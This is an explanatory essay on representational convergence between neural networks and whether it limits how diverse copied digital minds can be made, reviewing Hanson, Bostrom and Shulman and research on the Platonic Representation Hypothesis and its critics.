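# Representational convergence between neural networks as a limit on the diversity of copied minds

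## Copied minds, training histories and internal representations

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise information in similar ways. Machine-learning researchers study it mainly in vision and language models. It also matters for digital minds, which run as software, either as AI systems or as emulations of particular human brains. Software can be copied exactly, so one digital mind could become millions, all sharing any weakness in the original. An obvious remedy is to train the copies differently. The protection this gives depends on how different training can make them, and research on convergence offers some evidence about that.

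### One mind, many copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined a future in which engineers can model a human brain closely enough for the model to act like the original. He called such a model an upload. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so Hanson expected a very large population drawn from very few people. If scanning a brain stayed expensive, or computing became very cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

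In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make a similar point about digital minds in general. They observe that an operator could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. The template is the mind from which copies are made.

Exact copies make an attacker's work easier. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that experiments on such copies could reveal psychological vulnerabilities and help someone perfect an attack, which would then work on "an entire copy clan". The attacker needs only one captive copy. After each failed manipulation, the attacker can restore the copy to its earlier state, with no memory of the attempt, and try another. That first copy may not be hard to get. Hanson thought piracy might be a big problem for uploads, since an upload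 who lost a single copy could end up with millions of illicit ones.

Hanson and Shulman both discuss variety among copies, mostly as a matter of productivity. In 1994 Hanson thought that "reduced diversity of thought" might handicap a large family of copies in creative trades. In contract law and many other trades, he thought large numbers of standardised workers would have an advantage, especially in building a reputation. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) develops the scenario at book length, calling an emulated brain an "em" and all the copies of one person a "clan". In that scenario, it is cheaper to train one em and then copy it. Ems want productivity to vary widely among trainees but very little among workers.

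Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes the same practice more starkly. An operator trains thousands or millions of copies with different educational techniques, tests them, builds the next template from the best performers and deletes the rest. For work that requires loyalty, such as policing, the operator replaces each working copy after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state, before its values can drift. The copies vary only until the operator finds the one worth keeping. The population that goes to work is as uniform as the operator can make it, which would also help an attacker.

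Some pressures could make copies more different. Hanson suggested that an upload in a family of a million would try harder to be different, including in its values. He compared this to identical twins, who he said differ more when raised together than when raised apart. In the world he describes, though, most variety is between clans rather than within them. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his 2016 book, reports his view that a few hundred to perhaps a thousand scanned people would supply all the variation the economy needs. A thousand templates might keep one attack from reaching everybody, but each clan could still have billions of members.

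The diversification proposal is to put variety inside the clan. Each copy, or each group of copies, gets a different training history, in the hope that an attack perfected on one will fail on the others. A training history is everything that shaped a mind's internal settings, from their starting values to the latest thing it learned. Bostrom and Shulman's own safeguards against mental manipulation include stricter consent, limits on modification, better cybersecurity and a right for earlier saved states to veto later changes. Varying the copies is not on their list. (A saved state has the template's weaknesses too, which limits what backups can do.)

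Something close to the proposal exists for present-day AI agents. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns against treating agreement among agents as confirmation when they all run on the same or similar models, since they may all be wrong in the same way. It recommends varying the underlying models, training approaches and prompts, and accepting that individual agents may become less consistent or less efficient. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, with the strongest correlation among the largest and most accurate models. For comparison, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Still, the study covered largely different models from different companies, and copies of one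 template start out much more alike.

### What training changes

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. The outputs of all the units form the list that the next layer receives, and the last layer produces the answer. A RAND report on protecting AI models describes the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and the design can run as many copies of the network as their hardware allows.

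Training sets a network's weights. Each weight starts at a small random value, so the network's answers are worthless at first. The developer chooses an objective, which is a measure of error, such as how little probability the network gives to the correct label. A program then takes a batch of examples, computes the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Two runs that start from different random weights end with different weights even if everything else, including the data, is the same. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that is already trained. It is the usual way to adapt a model to a new task, and the closest equivalent in a network to a copied mind gaining its own experience.

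A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input at a given layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function *f* that assigns a vector of features to each input. A layer of 1,000 units turns each photograph into 1,000 numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. During training the points move, and photographs that call for similar treatment tend to end up near each other. In a simple chain of layers, the later layers work only from these numbers. An attacker who can alter a photograph so that its point lands among photographs of something else therefore has a good chance of changing the network's answer.

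### Three degrees of variation

"Different training" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much they leave in common.

- Same weights, different later training. The copies leave the template identical, and fine-tuning or experience then pulls them apart. All that the template had learned before the copying is their common starting point.
- Same design and data, new random start. The developer runs the whole training again from fresh random weights, with the same arrangement of layers and the same examples.
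- Different design, data or objective. The networks have different arrangements of layers, or learn from different examples, or minimise a different kind of error. A developer can of course change the random start as well.

Someone who copies a particular mind can make the copies differ only by training them differently afterward. Training again from a new random start produces another mind with the same education and requires repeating the whole training run, and an emulated person has no training run to repeat. Most research on convergence, however, compares networks that differ at least in their random start. These networks count as independently trained if they have separate random starts and exchange no weights, even if they share data and design.

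A new random start may also change a network less than the raw weights suggest. Huh and colleagues cite work in which networks of the same design, trained from different starts, reached the same low-error region of possible weights, or basin, once researchers had reordered their units to match. Using models from different companies does not remove all the overlap either. *AI in government resilience in an era of AI monoculture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that leading models often share variations of the transformer architecture, overlapping internet-scale training data and similar tuning techniques.

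### Measuring whether two networks agree

Two networks can represent the same information with different numbers. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reorders the list of numbers the layer produces for each input. Comparing two networks' lists entry by entry would therefore show differences that don't affect the networks' outputs. Researchers instead look at representational similarity, which is the extent to which two networks represent the same inputs as similar to each other.

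Huh and colleagues use a mutual nearest-neighbour score to measure how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. They run *n* inputs through both networks. For each input, they find the *k* other inputs with the closest representations in each network, then calculate the fraction of these *k* neighbours that are the same in both. The score is the average of these fractions over all *n* inputs. It is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both networks and 0 if no input has any neighbours in common.

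Suppose we have five photographs, of a cat, a dog, a horse, a car and a truck, and *k* is 2. Network A places them in that order along a line, at positions 0, 2, 5, 11 and 13. Network B places them evenly around a circle in the order cat, dog, horse, truck, car, so the car is next to the cat.

| Photograph | Two nearest in network A | Two nearest in network B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, car | 1/2 |
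| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| Horse | dog, cat | dog, truck | 1/2 |
| Car | truck, horse | truck, cat | 1/2 |
| Truck | car, horse | car, horse | 1 |

The overlaps add up to 3.5, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.7. With so few photographs, chance alone would produce much of that score. If network B's neighbours were random, each neighbour on network A's list would have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being on network B's list. Here that is 2/4, so two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average. If every list came from a separate random draw, they would score 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

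Larger samples make the score far more informative. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using *k* = 10 and 1,000 images at a time, which puts the chance level at 10/999, or about 0.01. A score of 0.7 in that setting would be strong evidence of agreement, but of a limited kind, because the score doesn't depend on the neighbours' order or distance, or on anything outside the nearest *k*.

### The argument against relying on varied histories

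Put next to the diversification proposal, the research on convergence suggests an argument with three premises.

1. Independent training gives at least as much variety as different histories given to copies of one template.
2. Independently trained, capable networks still share representations.
3. Shared representations bring shared exploitable weaknesses.

If all three are true, copies with varied histories still share features that let one attack or one fault affect many of them.

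The link between convergence and copied minds is an inference. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models that were not built as copies of a mind, while Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom studied the economics, ethics and security of copies. The inference takes the fewest steps when the copied mind is itself an artificial network of the kind that researchers have measured, and considerably more when it is an emulated brain.

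In this argument, the difference between independently trained networks is an upper limit on the difference between copies. Copies start with identical weights, so if networks that never shared a weight still develop similar representations, copies should end up at least as similar. This is plausible when the later training differs in the same way in both cases, for example when two copies and two new networks go through the same pair of contrasting courses. It is less secure otherwise, because a copy fine-tuned for a very long time on unusual data, towards a new objective, could end up further from the other copies than two networks that differ only in their random start.

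The premise about shared representations is close to the platonic representation hypothesis, which claims that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. The argument needs only the weaker claim that capable networks resemble one another, whether or not what they share is an accurate picture of the world. Even if that claim were false, the diversification proposal would still need its own support, because networks trained separately might differ greatly while fine-tuned copies stayed close to their template.

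Inferring shared weaknesses from shared representations is probably the largest step. An attack exploits a particular mistake, but a similarity score only measures whether two networks place the same inputs close together. Both networks might place the horse next to the dog and still fail on quite different doctored photographs. A direct test is to make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a network misjudges it, against the first network and try it on the second.

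Even if the argument that convergence limits the diversity of copied minds is sound, it doesn't establish how much. An attacker who can use one method against the whole clan is in a much better position than one who has to adapt it to each group of copies, so diversity could still be worthwhile even if it removed only half of the common weaknesses. But each separate training history gives up part of the saving from training one mind and copying it.

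## The view that capable networks converge on one model of the world

The idea that different networks might represent things alike began in philosophy, with the question of whether two differently built minds can share a concept. Paul Churchland promoted connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple units, to philosophers. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley, 2012) traces this role to a 1986 paper. He proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a brain's or a network's activity, and that nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two brains with different numbers of neurons have different spaces, so a position in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

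In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained networks on the same categorisation task, with different input encodings and numbers of internal units, and found that the distances between inputs were similar across the networks. Modern similarity scores use the same idea, and Townsend (2023) extended the original method to evaluate Churchland's account against later ones.

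Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, studied the question in much larger networks. They trained four image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and all four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of test images correctly. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose output correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each had also learned some rare features that the other lacked. Groups of units in two networks often represented the same small set of features but divided it differently among the units, which is a good reason to compare whole layers rather than single units.

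A stronger claim is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues call this the "Anna Karenina scenario", a name they credit to a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike. The platonic representation hypothesis adds that the shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Its name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a capable network learns something about the things that produced them.

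### The evidence from vision and language

Huh and colleagues first tested whether better vision models are more alike. Their 78 models were 17 vision transformers, ranging from very small to very large, 60 convolutional networks trained without labels, and one untrained network with random weights. They tried each model on 19 image tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the similarity within each group, using photographs from the Places-365 scene collection. The groups that solved more tasks had higher mutual nearest-neighbour scores, meaning that their models were more alike.

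Some of this trend may reflect whether the networks were trained on photographs, rather than their general ability. Of the 60 convolutional networks, 49 had the same design and objective but different training images, which for many of them were synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on photographs and represent them differently from a network trained on photographs.

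Comparing vision models with language models avoids this problem, because the two kinds never receive the same input. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They then checked whether images close together in a vision model's representation had captions close together in a language model's. Agreement rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Language models whose representations agreed more with those of DINOv2, a leading vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

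However, the agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1. An image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, whereas random lists would share about 0.1. The comparison used the best-matching pair of layers in each case, which raises the score that chance would produce. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

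Among the vision models, CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions, had representations most similar to those of language models. The similarity decreased after they were fine-tuned on image classification. Further training on a narrower objective can evidently move a network away from the common representation, and copies of a template could also be trained this way.

### Three pressures towards one solution

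Huh and colleagues propose that three pressures make networks converge, each by narrowing the range of representations that training is likely to produce.

The simplest reason proposed for convergence is task generality. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears, the muzzle, or the texture of the fur. If it also has to judge distance, name breeds and predict what the animal will do next, most of those shortcuts are no longer enough. A representation that works for every task on a list also works for any subset of them, so adding a task can shrink the set of adequate representations but never enlarge it. Huh and colleagues cite Cao and Yamins, who call this the contravariance principle: the harder the goal, the fewer solutions it has. More data has a similar effect, since every example is another constraint. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text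 also amounts to many tasks at once.

The argument from capacity is that larger networks are more likely to converge because they can compute more functions. A small network may be unable to compute the best representation for its objective, and two small networks with different designs will then learn different approximations. Two larger networks are more likely to both be able to compute the best representation, and to learn it. This assumes that there is one best representation, and that it is nearly the same for different objectives.

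More capacity could also work against convergence, because a network with a billion weights can fit the same data in far more ways than a network with a million. Huh and colleagues therefore add simplicity bias, which is the tendency of training to find simple fits even when nothing in the objective rewards them. They think this tendency grows with network size. Developers often strengthen it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the tendency does grow with size, the additional complicated fits available to larger networks don't matter much.

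The argument from tasks has a gap, though. Similarity scores compare networks' internal representations, but tasks constrain only their outputs. A later layer can undo what an earlier layer did, so two networks can give identical answers from quite different representations.

### Why similarity becomes mutual information

Huh and colleagues also describe mathematically what the networks might be converging on. They model the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event *z* into a picture *x*, and a writer describes the event in a caption *y*. Each network is a contrastive learner, trained to predict whether two observations belong together.

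1. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two pictures taken close together in time are *a* and *b*. Let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be how often each picture occurs overall.
2. The network receives pairs of pictures. A share *p* of them are positive pairs, taken close together in time, so the pair *a*, *b* turns up among them with probability *P*(*a*, *b*). The rest are negative pairs, drawn independently, in which it turns up with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*).
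3. The network has to judge which kind of pair it has. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair *a*, *b* is positive are *p* *P*(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *p*) *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)].
4. The logarithm of these odds is log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. The first term is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*, or PMI, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The second term is the same for every pair.
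5. The network computes its log odds as an inner product, *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*): it multiplies the two representations entry by entry and adds up the results. Training reduces its error, and the error is lowest when *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*, where *c* is a constant.

The inner product measures how similar the network makes two inputs, so the best possible network bases their similarity on how often they occur together relative to chance. Suppose red balls make up a tenth of events and dogs another tenth. By chance, 1% of nearby pairs would be a red ball and then a dog. If the true figure is 4%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the constant is zero, and the network should give the two pictures an inner product of 1.39.

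An inner product can't reproduce every table of numbers, but Huh and colleagues prove that it can reproduce this one if the probabilities in the world are smooth enough, a condition they admit is somewhat strict.

So far nothing connects pictures with captions. The connection comes from the assumption that observation is one-to-one: every event produces exactly one picture, and no two events produce the same picture. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, so PMI(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*ᵦ). If captions are one-to-one as well, the same holds for them, and

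*f*ₓ(*x*ₐ) · *f*ₓ(*x*ᵦ) − *c*ₓ = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*ᵦ) = *f*ᵧ(*y*ₐ) · *f*ᵧ(*y*ᵦ) − *c*ᵧ.

Apart from a constant, the picture network and the caption network end with the same similarities, although neither has seen the other's data.

The assumption fails for a black-and-white camera. Suppose green balls are as common as red ones but occur near dogs only as often as chance predicts, so their PMI with dogs is 0. Both balls come out the same grey in the camera's pictures. Grey balls make up 20% of events, and 5% of nearby pairs are a grey ball and then a dog, which gives a PMI of log 2.5, or about 0.92. A network trained on colour pictures learns 1.39 for the red ball and 0 for the green one, while a network trained on grey pictures learns 0.92 for both, however large it is and however much data it has.

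Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data by counting which colours occur close together in small photographs. From those counts alone they recovered roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, and they found a similar arrangement in how two language models represented 20 colour words. The test is small, but it doesn't depend on any network having seen both pictures and text.

### Limits that Huh and colleagues accept

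"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" treats the information lost between images and text as the most immediate objection to convergence. A caption can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. The paper suggests that the information two networks' inputs share, and the capacity of each network, limit how closely the networks can agree. In a preliminary test, a language model shortened detailed captions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation agreed with that of the image.

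This limit matters less for copied minds. Two copies of one template can have the same senses and read the same languages, so their inputs may share far more information than a photograph and its caption do. An operator could restrict what each copy sees, but each copy would then be less well informed.

Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that have to do well at many tasks, since a system with one narrow task may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of data. They also note that some of the similarity may come from researchers, who often aim for human-like reasoning and choose designs that suit the available chips. That similarity would still be real, but it would show little about where training leads by itself.

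The evidence for convergence also depends on how similarity is scored. Huh and colleagues first used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities between inputs in two networks, and found only a very weak trend towards convergence. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. Networks may therefore converge on which inputs are most alike without converging on how the other inputs are arranged.

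### A proof for linear networks

The derivation identifies the best representation for one kind of learner, but doesn't show that training finds it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a theorem about training itself, first stated in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The theorem applies to deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. These networks can compute only simple functions, but researchers often study them because they learn in some of the same ways as ordinary networks.

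The theorem compares two networks, A and B, which can differ in depth, width and starting weights. Each sits between two fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network, and these matrices can also differ. An input *x* reaches A as *Z*ₐ*x* and B as *Z*ᵦ*x*, where the two matrices *Z* are invertible, so neither transformation loses information. Both networks learn the same labels, which contain random noise. After training, every layer of A has the same representation as every layer of B, apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

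This is surprising because most solutions don't have that property. The output depends only on the product of the weight matrices. Multiplying one layer's matrix by an invertible matrix *T*, and the next layer's by the inverse of *T*, changes the representation between them but not the output. Infinitely many solutions therefore have equally low error, and almost all of them have different internal representations.

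Noise in training determines which of them a network learns. Ordinary training computes each step from a small batch of examples, which in theory works like a small extra penalty on the average squared gradient, a measure of how strongly single examples change the weights. Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *w*, whose product has to be 4. For inputs of a fixed size, the squared gradient is proportional to *u*² + *w*². This sum is 17 if the weights are 1 and 4, but 8 if both are 2, so training favours the balanced pair. In wider networks the same penalty picks out one representation, up to rotation. In Ziyin and Chuang's solution for that representation, the fixed matrices and the two views drop out of the equations, so the result depends only on the underlying data and labels, which A and B share.

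The result supports convergence but not Huh and colleagues' explanation of it. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they have the same capacity and are equally simple. There is also only one task. Ziyin and Chuang attribute the convergence to the symmetry between solutions and the way noisy training breaks it. They also list six conditions that prevent perfect agreement.

- Weight decay balances the sizes of the layers instead of their gradients, and this makes the inner layers depend on each network's view of the data.
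- Training in infinitely small steps, without noise, preserves a trace of the starting weights.
- If the two networks learn transformed versions of the labels, their representations differ.
- The same happens if each network's data contain features that the other's lack, unless the labels depend only on what the two have in common.
- A network can get stuck at an incomplete solution, known as a saddle point.
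- The shared solution can be too sharply curved for training to reach it with steps of the usual size.

Weight decay is on this list, although Huh and colleagues think it pushes networks towards simplicity and therefore towards convergence. Someone trying to diversify copies would probably be most interested in the labels and the data, because they are the easiest conditions to control. But the theorem shows only that these changes prevent perfect agreement, not how much they reduce it, and Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody had yet confirmed the prediction about labels experimentally.

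In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) examines whether two transducers that behave almost identically must have almost the same structure. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities, and Cifuentes uses it to model how a network might store its picture of the world. If the states are vectors that change linearly, the smallest versions of the two transducers must have almost the same structure, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds if the last state, action and output fully determine each new state. Without such restrictions, the result fails even for some simple behaviours. Similar behaviour therefore guarantees similar structure only if networks store their models of the world in one of these restricted forms, and the evidence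 that they do is still limited.

### Molecules, galaxies and simulated worlds

Scientific data test the hypothesis more strictly than captions do, because researchers know more about the reality the data describe. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models read a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms in space. The representations of these two kinds were more alike than those of vision and language models had been at their best. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate a model was, the closer its representation was to that of the most accurate one.

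The same study also found that models can converge by failing in the same way. When the researchers gave unfamiliar molecules to models trained mostly on materials, nearly all of the models produced almost the same representation, which carried little information. For copied minds, this may be the more worrying kind of convergence, because an attacker can choose unfamiliar inputs.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis in astronomy, where several instruments can observe the same object. They gave pictures of galaxies from different telescopes to eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday images or text. They then measured how well a simple linear formula could read each galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation from a model's representation. Models that did better on this test were also more alike in which galaxies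 their representations placed close together. Similarity measured by CKA showed no such relationship in most of the tests. Borrell and colleagues conclude that the networks share local neighbourhoods rather than one overall map, which is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

Model size predicted agreement less reliably. When Borrell and colleagues moved from a smaller model to a larger one, neighbour agreement rose in 60 of 96 comparisons, against 48 expected by chance. The main exception was DINOv3, a family in which smaller "student" models learn to imitate one large teacher. Larger students generally resembled the teacher more and the other families less, though the researchers caution that the DINOv3 models also differ in other aspects of their training. Still, a teacher with many students resembles a template with many copies more closely than a set of unrelated models does,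 and here the more capable students were closer to their own teacher.

Some of the same researchers later reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), which examined every layer of 36 models on matched observations of the same objects. All 139 comparisons showed more neighbour agreement than chance, but larger models did not agree more after controlling for representation width and model family. The researchers also fitted a formula for redshift, a measure of distance, to a model's representations of observations from one telescope. The formula explained about half of the variation for that telescope, but always did worse than guessing the average when applied to representations from another. Two representations can therefore group the same galaxies together and still store distance in different ways. The study mostly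 compared two views within one model, so it limits what neighbour agreement can show but does not measure how far separate networks differ.

World models add time to the comparison, because they predict how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for five simulated environments, each on top of a fixed vision network. For predictors built on two vision transformers trained in quite different ways, representations grew more like those of a reference model in most environments as training went on. The similarity usually fell when training began and then recovered, so it was not simply inherited from the vision networks.

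The predictor that used an older convolutional network stayed far from the others, which the researchers attribute to the network's design. It also planned poorly, succeeding in 26% of trials on an object-pushing task, compared with 90% for the reference model, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that it diverged because it was weak. However, all the predictors had the same design, so it remains unclear how far the convergence would extend to predictors built differently.

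### What the view implies for copies

If this view is right, an operator who wants varied copies has to accept some loss of capability. Few representations would be adequate for a wide range of work, whatever a copy's training history. Copies that differ a great deal would mostly be those that had learned less or found worse solutions. The kind of selection that Shulman describes would make variety harder to get, because the best performers would also be the most alike.

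Specialisation is the most promising way to make copied minds more diverse. The pressure to converge that comes from performing many tasks is weaker on a mind with a narrow job, and the decline in CLIP's agreement after fine-tuning suggests that further training can partly specialise a general network. A clan whose members had different jobs might therefore be more varied than its common origin suggests. But copies with the same job would still be alike, and every copy would have started with the template's general representation. Whether a specialist loses that representation or only adds to it would matter a great deal to an attacker.

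The view is less definite about timing. A score of 0.16 between images and captions leaves plenty of room for difference. Huh and colleagues predict that networks will become more alike as they become more capable, but they don't say how capable a network has to be before those differences disappear. A training scheme that made one generation of copies usefully different might therefore do less for the next, because the template had improved.

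## The view that separately trained networks stay different

Researchers who doubt the convergence view mostly accept its measurements but question what we can infer about two networks from a high similarity score. Some have found networks that perform equally well, or even give identical answers, yet differ a great deal inside. Others argue that two networks with similar representations may use them to compute different things. Either kind of difference could help a clan of varied copies, but only if it changes how the copies respond to an attack.

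### Networks that differ only in their random start

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures from ten categories, varying only the random starting weights. They then did the same with a second design. The networks within each group were almost equally accurate. The first ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test pictures correctly, and the second ten between 77.6% and 79%.

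The researchers showed every network 1,000 test pictures and, for each layer, recorded the distance between the representations of every pair of pictures. They defined the consistency of two networks as the squared correlation between their lists of distances, the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for. Consistency was very high in the first layer but fell with depth, to 44% in the first design and 71% in the second. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, it fell to 62% in one late layer and rose again to 84% in the layer before the output. In the smaller networks, a new random start made about as much difference as training on separate pictures of the same categories.

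Most of the differences between the networks were in how they represented individual pictures. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the 100 pictures in each category and compared only the distances between these averages, consistency in the last layer of the first design rose from 44% to 88%. The networks were fairly consistent in which categories they placed close together, but not in where they placed a particular cat among the cats. This is because training rewards a network for separating cats from dogs, but not for arranging the cats in any particular way. An adversarial example is a single altered picture, so these differences could well matter to an attacker.

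The 44% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds. It corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.67, and it rises to 74% with straight-line distances instead of the correlation-based ones that neuroscientists usually prefer. In *Visual perception of liquids*, a study from the same year, researchers trained one design 100 times with different starting weights and training sequences, and found very similar activity across all 100 networks. That study measured similarity with CKA, so the contrast may come from the measure as much as from the networks.

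Mehrer and colleagues also found that consistency between networks fell as their accuracy rose during training. Huh and colleagues expect more capable networks to be more alike, although they compared finished networks of different ability instead of following the same networks over time. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the differences between networks but didn't remove them.

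The 2020 paper advised neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain to study groups of them instead of a single one. Later researchers have treated this mainly as a warning about deep layers. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, for example, researchers compared networks with a visual area of the monkey brain and expected random starts to matter less for their results, because the AlexNet layer that best predicted the area had a consistency above 0.95.

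### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, comparing two networks that produce visually identical pictures of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites as parents of the next generation. Each picture was generated by a small network that took the position of a point and returned its colour. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. To make the second network, they gave the same layers new random weights and trained them in the usual way to reproduce the picture.

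In networks this simple, one can draw the activity of every unit as a picture. The evolved network has left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate units deal with the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull don't match until the last layer, and the units in earlier layers show a disorderly patchwork. Some single weights in the evolved network control the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

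Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they combined units and changed many weights at once in random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the network contains the same orderly features spread across many units, where looking at one unit at a time would miss them. However, their examples are few and very small, and the two networks differ in more than a random start, since people's choices over many generations shaped one while automatic training towards a fixed target shaped the other.

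The comparison is therefore between training histories, so it bears directly on the diversification proposal, and it isn't encouraging. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning was decisive. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face before the skull, so the final network inherited both. Copies would similarly inherit what their template had learned. If early learning shapes everything built on it, later courses may leave the copies with the same basic representations.

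The skulls also show that networks with different internals can share the same weaknesses. Each picture displays its network's output for every possible input, so the two networks agree on almost every input, and anything that fooled one through its inputs would fool the other. Their internal differences would matter only if an attacker could tamper with their weights or activity, or if the networks learned something new.

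### Why nearly equal answers are not enough

Two networks trained differently will rarely agree on every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what follows if the networks almost agree. They studied models that turn an input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), keep another vector *g*(*y*) for every possible answer *y*, and give each answer a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)). Many language models and image classifiers compute their final probabilities this way.

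Suppose two such models have vectors of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. According to an earlier theorem, their representations must then be the same apart from an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided the vectors use every dimension. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only almost the same, if the difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

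An example with four answers in two dimensions shows why. Networks A and B both place their answer vectors a quarter-turn apart, but A uses the order cat, dog, truck, car and B uses cat, truck, dog, car. In both, the representation of a photograph has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct answer's vector. If the answer vectors have length 3, its inner product with them is 3 for the correct answer, 0 for the two neighbours and −3 for the opposite answer. Taking the exponentials of these products and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities for a photograph of a cat.

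| Length of answer vectors | Network | Cat | Dog | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 90.7% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | B | 90.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | A | 99.99% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0.005% |
| 10 | B | 99.99% | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The KL divergence between the networks falls from about 0.13 at length 3 to about 0.0005 at length 10, and longer vectors would bring it as close to zero as we like. But the photographs' representations haven't moved. The cat is opposite the truck in network A and opposite the dog in network B. A linear transformation keeps opposite points opposite, so none can turn one arrangement into the other. The networks differ only in which wrong answer is more likely, and that difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence once all the wrong answers are very improbable.

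An attacker might notice the difference, though. In network A, the regions for cats and dogs share a border, so a small change to a cat image can make the network label it a dog. In network B, those regions meet only at the centre, and the same kind of change makes the network label the image a truck or a car. An attack that needed the label "dog" would have to change for network B, but an attack for which any wrong label would do might not.

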